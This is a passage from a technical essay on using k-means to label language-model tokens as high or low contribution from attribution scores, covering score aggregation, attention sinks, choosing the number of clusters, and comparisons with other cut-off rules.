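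Every token's embedding has the same number of dimensions, so the mean is the sum divided by a constant, and k-means gives the same labels for both. The norm can give different labels. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, and one token had scores of 0.5 and −0.5 while another had 0.3 and 0.3. The second token ranks higher by sum (0.6 against 0), but the first ranks higher by norm (0.71 against 0.42). Because the order changes, no cut-off on the norms can recover the labels that the sums would give.

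*AD-KD* (2023), which trains a small language model to imitate a larger one's attribution scores, ignores the sign of the scores because those within one embedding "would cannibalize each other" when combined. But this cancellation is informative when the aim is to explain an output, because if the scores within a token's embedding add up to zero, the token made no net difference according to the attribution method.

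*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) gives an example in which using a norm may have contributed to misleading scores. The paper used a version of integrated gradients to explain why a model favoured a word such as "liberal" or "conservative", and scored each token by the $L_2$ norm. Tokens near the start of the text got disproportionately high scores, which obscured the word that mattered, "Columbia". The paper concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models, but because it used a norm, the example doesn't show whether the usual sum would have failed too.

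There are even more choices with plain gradients. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists six versions of one gradient method. They differ in which of three ways they combine the embedding scores and in whether they take the gradient of the probability or the logit.

### From word pieces to words

A rare word often consists of several tokens, and a label on a fragment such as "rie" is hard to interpret. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, therefore uses whole words by default. Researchers disagree about how to calculate a word's score from the scores of its tokens.

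*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the Shapley values of each word's pieces, so that the word scores have the same total as the piece scores. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages them, so that a word doesn't score higher just because it has more pieces. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also averages scores when it moves from tokens to sentences. *DocXEval* (2026) adds up the scores in each group and then scales the totals down for larger groups, for much the same reason.

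An example from *DePass* shows that this choice can decide a label. The prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieus is", and the surname has three pieces, which scored 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36. *DePass* can also treat a word as one unit from the start, which gave the surname 4.12, well below the sum of its pieces. Running k-means on the three versions gives:

| How the word is scored | tongue | Darrieus | mother | High cluster |
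|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pieces | 9.69 | 6.05 | 2.09 | tongue, Darrieus |
| Mean of the pieces | 9.69 | 2.02 | 2.09 | tongue |
| Whole word as one unit | 9.85 | 4.12 | 2.29 | tongue |

The first row looks the most sensible because the prompt asks about Darrieus, but that makes it plausible, not necessarily correct. The sum tends to be higher for words that the model splits into many pieces, and the mean can be low for a word with only one high-scoring piece.

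Scoring whole words directly avoids the choice, and it is easy with leave-one-out removal or Shapley values because you can remove all of a word's pieces together. Some evidence suggests it also works better. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) found that removal-based scores were much more reliable on word-based tasks when the researchers altered whole words than when they combined finer scores afterwards. The study used speech, so the result may not hold for text.

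### Tokens that absorb the score

Many models put a special token at the start of every text. Suppose we add one to the film review and it scores 5.0. The cut-off rises to 2.60, the start-of-text token is the only one in the high cluster, and "superb" is now low, along with "the". Any score above about 1.94 would produce the same labels. Rescaling can't fix this, but removing the token before clustering restores the original labels. Removing it after clustering would leave the review with no high tokens.

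This happens with real scores, especially those based on attention. In the *DePass* example about the capital of France, the start-of-text token had an average attention weight of 0.30, and every other token had 0.14. K-means would label only the start-of-text token high, and without it the scores are too similar to be worth splitting. A gradient score that used a norm also ranked the start-of-text token first, at 0.40, with "capital" next at 0.17. *DePass*'s own method gave it −0.30, the lowest score in the prompt.

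Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98% of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Yet the token carries almost no information about the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that models use it to avoid mixing information from different tokens too much, since attention given to the first token doesn't go to other tokens.

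Filtering out special tokens doesn't always solve the problem. The same paper found that a model trained without a start-of-text token forms a slightly weaker sink at whatever token comes first, and *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports sinks in models that have no such token. In such models the sink may be an ordinary word, which could also matter to the answer.

A large score for the start-of-text token can be correct. If a model always saw the token in training, removing it makes the model much worse, so leave-one-out could give it a very large score. But the token is the same in every prompt, so it can't explain why a particular prompt produced its output.

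*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) excludes special tokens when it removes input tokens one at a time to test its scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also leaves out punctuation and formatting markers, to reduce noise. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) keeps only the words of the task and drops the surrounding instructions.

Excluding punctuation is risky because it can remove a token that holds most of the total score. In another *DePass* example, the prompt lists fruits with their colours and ends with "apple:", and the model should answer "red". Integrated gradients gave 0.98 of the total to the colon after "banana". Without punctuation and the start-of-text token, every remaining score rounds to zero, and k-means would split the tokens by tiny differences. The colon's high score may reflect a flaw in the method or something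 odd about the model, and excluding the colon would hide either one.

Even a token that scores zero can change the labels. When "superb" scores 0.95, for instance, it is alone in the high cluster. Adding a full stop with a score of 0 makes "slow" high too, because the extra token makes the low cluster larger and lowers its mean. So it's best to decide which tokens to include before looking at the labels.

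### Clustering many prompts together

So far, each prompt has had its own cut-off. Pooling the scores from many prompts and running k-means once would instead give them all the same cut-off. Rescaling all the pooled scores together still doesn't change the labels. But rescaling each prompt separately before pooling multiplies the scores from different prompts by different numbers, so the proof no longer applies.

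Suppose we give the film classifier a second text, "It starts at nine", which says nothing about whether the film is any good. The absolute scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, so no word has much influence. Pooling these with the film review's absolute scores gives:

| Scaling of each prompt before pooling | High cluster |
|---|---|
| None | slow, superb |
| Divide by the prompt's sum | superb, nine |
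| Min-max scaling | slow, superb, nine |
| Z-scores | slow, superb, nine |

"Nine" moved the output by 0.03, the same as the first "was" in the film review, but after any of the three scalings "nine" is in the high cluster and "was" is in the low one. Dividing by the sum also puts "slow" in the low cluster, although "slow" had fifteen times the effect of "nine".

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) normalises its Shapley values "to ensure comparability across different inputs and models", but the normalised scores are comparable only as shares of each prompt's total. A token with half of the total gets the same score whether that total is large or tiny, so the normalised scores can't show that a prompt has no influential tokens. Clustering each prompt separately has the same weakness and would also label "nine" high.

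Pooling the raw scores keeps that information, but it only makes sense if they all measure the same kind of output in the same units. A change of 0.20 in a probability is a very different effect from a change of 0.20 in the log-probability of a long answer. Raw scores can also hide a real pattern. Shankar and colleagues measured the target object's score minus the average of the others, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every score. Shifting the scores still worked much better than leaving them raw, presumably because their procedure also rescaled each picture's scores, which kept a few pictures with very large numbers from dominating the analysis.

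Pooling the unscaled scores is better for finding tokens that had a large effect anywhere in a dataset, while clustering each prompt's scores separately is better for finding the most influential tokens in each prompt. Results from separate clustering should include how much the output changed in each prompt, so that readers can tell whether a token labelled high, such as "superb" or "nine", had a large effect.

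## Are there really two groups, and what if k is not 2?

With k = 2, k-means splits any list of scores that aren't all equal into two groups, even when they form a single group. This is why it labels "nine" high in "It starts at nine", where no word had much influence. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, warns that always getting exactly k clusters falsely suggests success.

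Whether the two groups need a gap between them depends on what the labels are for. Statisticians distinguish classification, which requires separate groups, from dissection, which divides a collection whether or not it has gaps. In *A Review of Classification*, Cormack writes, "All collections of entities can be dissected: not all can be classified". Dissection is enough if you only want a few tokens to highlight. But people tend to read the labels as two kinds of token, those the model relied on and those it didn't, and that reading needs evidence of a gap.

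### How well a single group splits

A natural way to judge a split is the share of the variance it removes, which is $1 - W/T$. A split that leaves every score equal to its cluster's mean removes 100%. The trouble is that the best split removes a lot even when there is only one group. These are the figures for long lists of scores drawn from four standard distributions, none of which contains two groups:

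| Distribution | Best cut-off | Share labelled high | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | the mean | 50% | 64% |
| Uniform | the midpoint | 50% | 75% |
| Exponential | 1.59 times the mean | 20% | 65% |
| Pareto with exponent 3 | 1.82 times the mean | 5% | 46% |

If a normal distribution is split at its centre, each half has its mean $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ standard deviations from the centre, so the split removes $2/\pi$ of the variance, or 64%. If a uniform distribution is split at its centre, each half is half as wide as the whole and has a quarter of the variance, so the split removes the other 75%.

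The exponential distribution is a better comparison for absolute attribution scores, because it has many small values, few large ones and none below zero. We can set its mean to 1, since rescaling doesn't change the best split. A share $p = e^{-c}$ of the values then lies above a cut-off $c$. However high the cut-off, the values above it exceed it by 1 on average, so $\mu_H = c + 1$. The two cluster means, weighted by the clusters' sizes, must average to 1, which gives the other mean and the distance between them:

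$$\mu_L = 1 - \frac{c\,e^{-c}}{1 - e^{-c}} \qquad\qquad \mu_H - \mu_L = \frac{c}{1 - e^{-c}}$$

The best cut-off is halfway between the means. Since $\mu_H$ is 1 above the cut-off, $\mu_L$ must be 1 below it, and the means are exactly 2 apart. So:

$$c = 2\,(1 - e^{-c}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx 1.59, \qquad p \approx 0.203$$

The variance removed is $p(1-p)(\mu_H - \mu_L)^2 = 0.203 \times 0.797 \times 4$, which is about 0.65. An exponential distribution with mean 1 also has a variance of 1, so this is 65% of the total. K-means labels about a fifth of the values high in a list with no gap.

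The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so very large values are much more common than in an exponential distribution. With exponent 3, doubling a threshold leaves one-eighth as many values above it. The same steps give a high cluster containing only 5% of the values. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* describes its attribution scores for the connections inside a model as heavy-tailed, with a small fraction of the connections holding 99% of the total. Because a smooth, heavy-tailed distribution can produce a small high cluster, such a cluster is not strong evidence on its own that a few items are special.

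### The film review's 81%

The best split of the film review's absolute scores removes 81% of the variance, which is more than any figure in the table, but the table is for long lists, and short lists are easier to split. Splitting two different scores removes all of the variance. The best split of three different scores removes at least 75%, and exactly 75% only when the scores are evenly spaced.

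Nine scores are still a small sample. Suppose we place nine scores at the average positions of nine draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, running from 0.11 to 2.83. The best split removes 74% of their variance, not 65%. Raising the largest score to 4.2 without changing the others would increase this to 81%, like the film review's. The largest of nine draws is at least that big in about one list in eight, and other arrangements could reach 81% too, so the film review's result isn't unusual for a single skewed group. Its cut-off of 1.80 times the mean and its share of high words, two of nine or 22%, also look similar to the exponential figures.

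Removing the top tokens gives another reason to doubt that "slow" and "superb" form a natural group. If we remove "superb" and rerun k-means, "slow" is alone in the high cluster and the split again removes 81% of the variance. If we remove "slow" too, the high cluster becomes "ending", "but" and "film", and the split removes 79%. There are fewer tokens at higher scores, and k-means produces a split that looks convincing each time.

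The share also doesn't measure how much the tokens mattered. For "It starts at nine", the split removes 100% of the variance because the other three words have identical scores.

A standard significance test for a difference between the two cluster means can't settle the question. Schubert points out that the test is invalid because k-means has already chosen the groups to separate the means. The two halves of a single normal distribution have means 1.6 standard deviations apart, so with enough scores the difference would be significant every time.

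A valid test has to compare the best split with the best splits of data that form one group. Engelman and Hartigan (1969) tabulated how large the best split's ratio of between-group to within-group variation gets when all the values come from one normal distribution. *Asymptotic Distributions for Clustering Criteria* (Hartigan, 1978) works out how the smallest possible $W$ varies in large one-dimensional samples. Neither result helps much with the film review, because absolute scores aren't normally distributed and there are only nine of them.

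### When one group is much larger

K-means can also mislabel tokens when there really are two groups. It is mildly biased toward clusters of similar size, which becomes a serious problem when one group is much larger than the other, as it usually is in a long prompt with a few important tokens.

*A Generalization of Otsu's Method and Minimum Error Thresholding* (Barron, 2020) demonstrates this with Otsu's method, which makes the same split as k-means. The example has two flat groups of different sizes with an obvious gap between them, and Otsu's method cuts the larger group in half. Minimum error thresholding, an older alternative that fits a separate bell curve to each side of the cut-off, also misses the gap. It puts the cut-off at one end, so a single curve covers nearly everything.

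K-means can split a large group of token scores instead of separating a few outliers from it. Suppose 100 tokens have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and two more score 1.5. The best two-cluster split has a cut-off of about 0.53 and labels 49 tokens high, 47 of them from the larger group. The two outlying tokens would each have to score about 2.6 for k-means to give them their own cluster.

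Barron's remedy also fits a bell curve to each side, but it adds prior assumptions about how spread out each group should be and what share of the values should fall on each side. Making the first assumption very weak gives minimum error thresholding, and making it extremely strong, with a spread close to zero, gives Otsu's method. A wide range of settings in between finds the gap in the example. The second assumption is useful if you know, for instance, that most of a scanned page is not ink.

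The method outperformed Otsu's on a set of scanned handwritten documents, with an accuracy score of 88.8 out of 100 against 87.2. Choosing the best possible cut-off for each document would have given 90.7. The method works on any sorted list of values, so you could run it on attribution scores. But it has four settings, which Barron tuned on eight documents where the correct answer was known. Token scores usually have no known correct answer, so you would also have to justify your choice of settings.

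### Three or more clusters

If two clusters don't fit the scores, we can ask for more. These are the best clusters for the film review's absolute scores:

| k | Clusters, from highest to lowest | $W$ | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | slow, superb / the other seven | 0.130 | 81% |
| 3 | superb / slow / the other seven | 0.029 | 96% |
| 4 | superb / slow / ending, but, film / the other four | 0.006 | 99% |

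With k = 3, "slow" moves from the top cluster to a middle cluster of its own, although its score hasn't changed. With k = 2, it had to be in one of two clusters, and it joined "superb" by a narrow margin. Barron illustrates the general problem with three separate groups. Otsu's method arbitrarily puts the middle group with one of the other two, because its objective favours neither choice.

We can't tell from the table which k is right, because $W$ falls with every extra cluster until each different score has its own. Even for a uniform distribution, splitting it into k equal slices leaves only $1/k^2$ of the variance, so three clusters remove 89% and four remove 94%. The popular elbow method is to plot $W$ against k and look for the point where the curve flattens. Schubert shows that these plots look similar whether or not the data contain groups, and argues that people should stop using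 them. The apparent bend also depends on the scale of the axes.

With signed scores, three clusters are more useful than two. The film review then splits into "slow" at −0.45, seven words near zero, and "superb" at 0.90. A reader would probably want these negative, near-zero and positive groups, whereas k = 2 oddly gave "slow" the same label as "the". If we explain the probability of "negative" instead of "positive", the two outer clusters swap places, but each cluster keeps the same words.

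But k-means doesn't treat zero specially. If "slow" had scored −0.05, the three clusters would be "superb" alone; "ending", "but" and "film"; and "slow" with the remaining four words. No cluster would contain only negative scores. If the sign matters, it's safer to separate positive from negative scores first and then decide how large a score has to be to count.

A third cluster can also separate the remaining tokens when one score is extreme. When we added a start-of-text token with a score of 5.0, it was the only token in the high cluster. With k = 3, it is still alone in the top cluster, but "slow" and "superb" form the middle cluster and the other seven words form the lowest. Removing the token first is simpler, but the example shows why k should be fixed before anyone looks at the labels. Otherwise, someone could choose k = 2 to make "slow" count as important, or choose k = 3 and report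 only the top cluster to exclude it.

### The silhouette score

Several methods try to choose k from the data. The silhouette score checks whether each item is closer to its own cluster than to the next one. For one token, let $a$ be the average distance to the other scores in its cluster, and $b$ the average distance to the scores in the nearest other cluster. Then:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

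A value near 1 means the token fits its cluster well, and a negative value means another cluster is closer. A token alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score for the whole split is the average over all tokens, and the usual rule is to pick the k with the highest average.

For the film review's absolute scores, the average silhouette is 0.70 with k = 2, 0.59 with k = 3 and 0.51 with k = 4, so the rule gives two clusters. But "slow" is 0.45 away from "superb" and only 0.38 away from the low words on average. Its silhouette is therefore −0.17, which means that by this measure it is in the wrong cluster.

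The silhouette score can't identify a single group, because calculating $b$ requires a second cluster. On Schubert's test data, it was highest with four clusters for uniform data and three for a single normal distribution. It can also be misleadingly high for short prompts. "It starts at nine" averages 0.75, higher than the film review, because three of its tokens have identical scores and fit their cluster perfectly.

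### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the real data with random data that has no clusters. The usual version draws the random data from a uniform distribution over the same range. If $W_k$ is the within-cluster sum of squares for k clusters, and $W^*_k$ is the same quantity for a random dataset, then:

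$$\text{Gap}(k) = \text{mean}\bigl(\log W^*_k\bigr) - \log W_k$$

A large gap means the real data cluster more tightly than the random data. The rule chooses the smallest k that meets this condition:

$$\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$$

The margin $s_{k+1}$ allows for chance. It is the standard deviation of $\log W^*_{k+1}$ across the random datasets, increased slightly because the number of simulations is limited. Since k can be 1, this method can return "one group".

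The rule would probably stop at one cluster for the film review. Going from one cluster to two lowers $\log W$ by 1.67. For a long list of uniform scores, the drop would be $\log 4$, or 1.39, and for a list of nine it would usually be larger. The second cluster therefore improves the gap by at most 0.28. For nine scores, $s_2$ is roughly 0.4, so that improvement is too small for the rule to accept a second cluster. These nine scores vary too much by chance to establish a second group, so the result doesn't show that there is only one.

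In longer prompts, the important tokens may be too small a share for the gap statistic to detect them as a separate group. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated 1,530 points in two groups whose centres were five standard deviations apart, and made the group sizes increasingly unequal. The gap statistic found both groups when one was up to four times larger than the other, but missed the second at eight times, and they calculated a limit of about six. The uniform benchmark gives nearly the same limit for single numbers at that separation, because splitting off a smaller group can't remove more than 75% of the variance. A prompt with 95 unimportant tokens and five important ones has a ratio of 19, well above the limit.

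The method can also find too many clusters. Mohajer and colleagues cite earlier reports that it does this and that it has trouble with exponential data. On Schubert's test data, it correctly returned one group for the normal distribution but 14 or 21 for the uniform distribution, depending on the largest k allowed.

The result also depends on software defaults. According to R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters*, R's standard function adds up plain distances by default, with an option to square them as the 2001 paper proposed. Its default rule for choosing k also differs from the one above. The result depends on random simulations too, although according to the page, 500 of them give quite stable results. Tied scores can also leave the gap statistic undefined. With two clusters, "It starts at nine" has a $W$ of exactly zero, and zero has no logarithm.

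### The dip test

The dip test, from Hartigan and Hartigan, doesn't use clusters at all. It checks whether the scores have more than one peak. Let $F_n(x)$ be the share of scores at or below $x$. The dip is the distance from $F_n$ to the closest distribution with a single peak:

$$D = \min_{F \text{ with one peak}} \; \max_x \, \lvert F_n(x) - F(x) \rvert$$

The test then calculates how often a uniform sample of the same size would have a dip at least this large. The uniform distribution is a cautious reference because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution most easily mistaken for one with several peaks. If a dip this large is common in uniform samples, the scores are compatible with one peak, which in this test means one group, but there could still be a second peak that the test didn't detect.

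The film review's absolute scores have a dip of about 0.083. The smallest possible dip for nine different scores is 0.056, so a single peak near zero with a long tail fits them well. The scores for "slow" and "superb" are far from the others and from each other, so they look like a tail rather than a second peak.

A single high token can never produce a second peak, however large its score. The dip test will therefore miss the clearest case of high and low contribution, a prompt where one word determines the answer. Even two high tokens with nearly equal scores would raise the dip only slightly. If "slow" had scored 0.89, the film review's dip would rise only to about 0.11.

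Pooling the scores from many prompts gives the gap statistic and the dip test more data, provided the scores are in comparable units. But two peaks in the pooled scores might come from two kinds of prompt, one with large scores and one with small scores, rather than from two kinds of token within each prompt.

### Choosing k in circuit discovery

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows how the gap statistic behaves on real attribution scores, although it clusters whole prompts rather than tokens. It tried every k from 2 to 20, comparing the real data with 20 random datasets each time. Because the search began at 2, it could not have returned a single group.

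The method did reasonably well when the prompts came from clearly different tasks, such as arithmetic and working out which person in a sentence receives an object. K-means with the gap statistic gave 7 clusters for GPT-2, 7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 for Llama-3.1-8B, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. But the number of clusters depended on the clustering method. For the same Qwen mixture, the other three versions tested gave 8, 12 and 13.

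For variants of a single task, the gap statistic tended to produce too many clusters, so the researchers set k to the number of variants they had included. They call this an oracle choice because someone studying unfamiliar prompts wouldn't know the number.

The paper also compares its clusters with random groups of the same sizes. The comparison uses each group's circuit, meaning the set of connections that best accounts for the model's behaviour on that group's prompts. Earlier tests had given the strongest evidence that the model used different mechanisms in seven pairs of variants. The clusters' circuits clearly separated the two variants in four of those pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two. For the other pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups, even with k set to the right number. The paper leaves choosing k automatically for such mixtures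 as an open problem.

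## How does k-means compare with other ways of choosing the cut-off?

Most published work uses a simpler rule than k-means to turn attribution scores into labels. Each rule depends on an assumption about how many tokens are important, how high the important tokens score, or what share of the total score they make up.

A fixed cut-off labels every token above a chosen score high, which assumes that a score means the same thing in every prompt. *VISTA* (2026), a method for visualising token importance, labels scores high above 0.5, medium from 0.2 to 0.5 and low below 0.2. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) mention an earlier study that used 0.1, and point out that scores tend to be lower in longer sentences. Rescaling the scores can also change the labels, which isn't true of k-means. With a cut-off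 of 0.1, the film review has four high words using the absolute scores, three using shares of the total, and five after min-max scaling.

Top-n selection instead labels a fixed number of tokens as high. Researchers who have human annotations often set n to the average number of words people marked, as *Learning to Explain* did. This assumes that the model relies on about as many words as people mark, and that the number is the same for every text. Others base n on the length of the text. Kamp and colleagues cite a study that set n to a quarter of the average sentence length, which came to 11 tokens.

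A quantile rule keeps a percentage of the scores, such as the top 20%. Within one prompt, this is top-n selection with n proportional to length, so it assumes that longer texts have more important tokens. Taking the top 20% of the pooled scores from many prompts gives a fixed cut-off chosen from the data, so a prompt with only small scores can have no high tokens.

Another rule labels tokens as high, starting from the highest score, until they hold a set share of the total. Using this rule means assuming that the remaining tokens are negligible together, not just individually. The right share depends heavily on how concentrated the scores are. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* used 99% for connections inside a model. In the film review, that share would make every word high except the second "the".

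The above-uniform rule labels a token high if its share of the total is at least one divided by the number of tokens. This means scoring at least the mean, so using the rule assumes that the important tokens are the above-average ones. In *IMEX*, which uses tables of business data rather than text, Massi (2026) raises the cut-off to 1.2 times the uniform share and leaves testing other values to future work.

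Two more rules use information that k-means does not use. Peak detection uses word order, on the assumption that an important token stands out from its neighbours. The other rule is based on the assumption that removing the best set of tokens changes the output most, so the model is run again with different numbers of tokens removed, and the number that produces the largest change is kept.

### Three rules on the film review

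The table below compares three of these rules with k-means, all applied to the review's absolute scores. The last two columns show the same comparison after a small change to the scores.

| Rule | High words | If "superb" scores 0.95 | If we add a full stop scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | slow, superb | superb | slow, superb |
| Top-n with n = 3 | slow, ending, superb | no change | no change |
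| 90% of the total | film, slow, but, ending, superb | no change | no change |
| Above-uniform share | slow, superb | no change | slow, ending, superb |

All four rules rank the words in the same order and differ only in where they put the cut-off. Top-n selection includes "ending" because *Learning to Explain* set n to 3 for film reviews, a choice that doesn't depend on this review. The 90% rule keeps five words because the first four make up only 89.3% of the total.

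K-means and the above-uniform rule give the same labels for the original review, but "ending" scores 0.20, only just below the mean of 0.208. Adding a full stop lowers the mean to 0.187, and the above-uniform rule then labels "ending" high.

The k-means cut-off is usually higher than the overall mean. It is halfway between the two cluster means, while the overall mean is closer to the mean of the larger cluster, which is usually the low one. K-means therefore usually labels the same tokens high as a cut-off at the overall mean would, or fewer. The difference can be large. In a long list of exponentially distributed scores, 37% are above the mean, but k-means labels only 20% high.

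The scores can't tell us whether "ending" belongs in the high group. We would have to see how the model behaves without it.

### Agreement between attribution methods

The number of high tokens also affects how much attribution methods seem to agree. They often don't agree much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a 2022 comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5 (1 means that two methods put everything in the same order, and 0 that their orders are unrelated). When researchers compare only the top n tokens, as they often do, the measured agreement depends on n.

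Kamp and colleagues studied this with DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from e-SNLI, a dataset in which people had highlighted the words that explain the right answer. A pair had 21 tokens on average, and people highlighted about four. They compared six attribution methods. Four of them, including integrated gradients, used gradients. The other two altered the input: LIME and a version of Shapley values called Partition SHAP.

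Their measure of agreement starts by asking what fraction of the methods selected each token. It then averages this fraction over the tokens that at least one method selected. If there are $m$ methods and $S_j$ is the set of $n$ tokens that method $j$ selects, this simplifies to:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{n}{\lvert S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_m \rvert}$$

Suppose two methods each select four tokens and have two in common. Together they select six different tokens, so their agreement is 4/6, or 0.67. If they had none in common, their agreement would be 4/8, or 0.5, which is the lowest possible score for a pair.

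Larger sets also overlap more by chance. If two methods each picked four of 21 tokens at random, their agreement would average about 0.56. With 11 tokens each it would be about 0.68, and with all 21 it would be 1. When a study reports high agreement at a large n, most of that agreement may be due to chance.

When every method used the same n, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with each other most, especially when n was small. The pairs that agreed least all included integrated gradients or gradient-times-input, which multiplies each gradient by the token's embedding. Agreement between methods generally rose with n, except for LIME and Partition SHAP, which already agreed well. Agreement with the human highlights also generally rose.

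Kamp and colleagues then used peak detection to choose n separately for each method and sentence. A token is a peak if it scores higher than both neighbours and the sentence's mean. This avoids selecting several words of one phrase, such as "a man in a suit", when one can stand for the rest.

Anyone using peak detection has to decide how to treat the ends of the text. In the film review, "superb" is the last word, so it has no neighbour on the right, and a strict reading of the definition leaves "slow" as the only peak. When we add a full stop that scores zero, the peaks are "slow", "ending" and "superb".

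Choosing n this way brought integrated gradients and gradient-times-input closer to the other methods, but the gains were small. Agreement was 0.10 higher than with n = 1 for gradient-times-input and 0.01 higher for integrated gradients. It was only 0.02 and 0.01 higher, respectively, than with n = 4, the human average, and no higher than with any n above 5.

Some of that gain may come from set size, since larger sets tend to agree more. Peak detection selected an average of 7.3 tokens per sentence for integrated gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. The study is better evidence that n affects agreement than that peaks are the right tokens to select. It also covers only one small model and one task.

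Later work supports the main point. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that setting n too high "artificially" raises agreement, while setting it too low leaves out important tokens. It keeps both conditions for a peak, because selecting every above-average token would include groups of neighbouring words and inflate agreement again. It also notes that earlier ways of choosing n for each input did not explicitly account for negative scores.

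*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found that agreement also rose with n for models that summarise news. The highest agreement was 0.75 on XSum and 0.60 (at n = 11) on CNN/Daily Mail, which has longer articles.

More recent work questions whether agreement is the right goal. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between methods is informative only if they make the same choices, such as which baseline to use and how to alter the input. Otherwise they measure different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as tokens or whole words. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also uses simulated data to examine how the choice of baseline can lead to misinterpretation.

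K-means chooses the size of the high cluster separately for each method, so two methods can appear to agree more just because their high clusters are large. A comparison of k-means labels should therefore report the cluster sizes and the overlap expected by chance.

### Choosing the number by its effect on the output

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, let the model's behaviour decide how many tokens to select. Their method works like this for each text:

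1. Rank the tokens by attribution score.
2. Mask the highest-scoring token, run the model, and measure how far its output probabilities move.
3. Do the same with the top two tokens, the top three and so on, up to a limit.
4. Keep the number of tokens that moved the output most.

They tested it with six attribution methods on film reviews, news articles, medical trial abstracts and a reading-comprehension task. The limit was 10% of the text for the medical abstracts and 20% for the others. For comparison, they also selected the full 10% or 20% every time.

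The flexible sets were shorter, averaging 16% of the text for film reviews and news, 15% for reading comprehension and 7% for medical abstracts. Their effect on comprehensiveness depended on the dataset. These are the ratios of their scores to those of the fixed-length sets when the method selects the highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the text. Each range covers the six attribution methods. Higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency here, but lower is better in DeYoung and colleagues' version of sufficiency.

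| Dataset | Average words | Comprehensiveness ratio | Sufficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 18 | 0.8–1.0 | 0.9–1.0 |
| News | 36 | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 305 | 1.1 | 0.7–0.9 |
| Medical abstracts | 363 | 1.0–1.2 | 0.8–1.1 |

On the two datasets with long texts, the flexible sets were at least as comprehensive as the fixed ones, even though they were shorter. On the short texts they were no better and often slightly worse. They were usually less sufficient, probably because a smaller set gives the model fewer words. When the method had to select one unbroken run of words, choosing the length helped comprehensiveness more, by up to 1.5 times on the medical abstracts.

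The choice of attribution method mattered more than the number of tokens. On reading comprehension, the best single method with a fixed length had a comprehensiveness of 0.42. Choosing the length for each text raised this to 0.46, while choosing the attribution method for each text raised it to 0.59. Choosing both, and whether to select separate words or an unbroken run, gave 0.69. So someone unhappy with their k-means labels may gain more from trying other attribution methods than from changing the cut-off.

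The gains in comprehensiveness are less impressive than they look, because the method picks the set whose removal changes the output most, which is almost exactly what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency is a more independent check, and the flexible lengths usually did worse on it.

Later work has put both measures into the choice. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used them to improve the citations that a language model adds to its answers. The model proposes several sets of sentences to cite for a statement, and the method keeps the set with the highest reward. If $r$ is the statement, $C$ is the whole context and $E$ is the set of cited sentences, the reward is:

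$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The first term is high if the cited sentences alone make the statement likely, and the second is low if removing them makes it unlikely. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, the model's original citations had a citation score of 64.1 out of 100. Choosing citations by how much their removal lowered the statement's probability raised the score to 66.6. Choosing them by how likely they made the statement on their own gave 67.0, and combining the two gave 68.8.

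Chuang and colleagues used a rule based on the model's behaviour, but they still had to choose a limit on length. By default, they rejected any proposal that cited more than 384 tokens unless it was a single sentence. Without that limit, the average citation grew from 93 to 122 tokens, and a smaller share of the cited text supported the statement.

Trinh and colleagues raise a more basic objection to this kind of reward. A sentence can support the answer and still get a low reward if the model already learned the fact in training. The same problem affects Chrysostomou and Aletras's method, and it affects k-means whenever the scores come from removing text.

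### Cut-offs in recent systems

*SelfCite* also includes a way to turn attribution scores directly into citations, which the researchers used to create training examples. They started with ContextCite's score for each sentence in the context. The score estimates how much including the sentence raises the log-odds of the statement, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of anything else. The conversion has five steps:

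1. Discard every sentence that scores below 1.5.
2. Merge neighbouring sentences that remain into one passage, with the highest of their scores.
3. Apply a softmax, so that the passages' scores become shares that add up to 1.
4. Take passages from the highest share down until they hold at least 0.7 of the total.
5. If there are more than four passages, keep only the top four.

The first step uses a cut-off of 1.5 in log-odds, so a sentence counts only if it multiplies the odds of the statement by about 4.5 or more.

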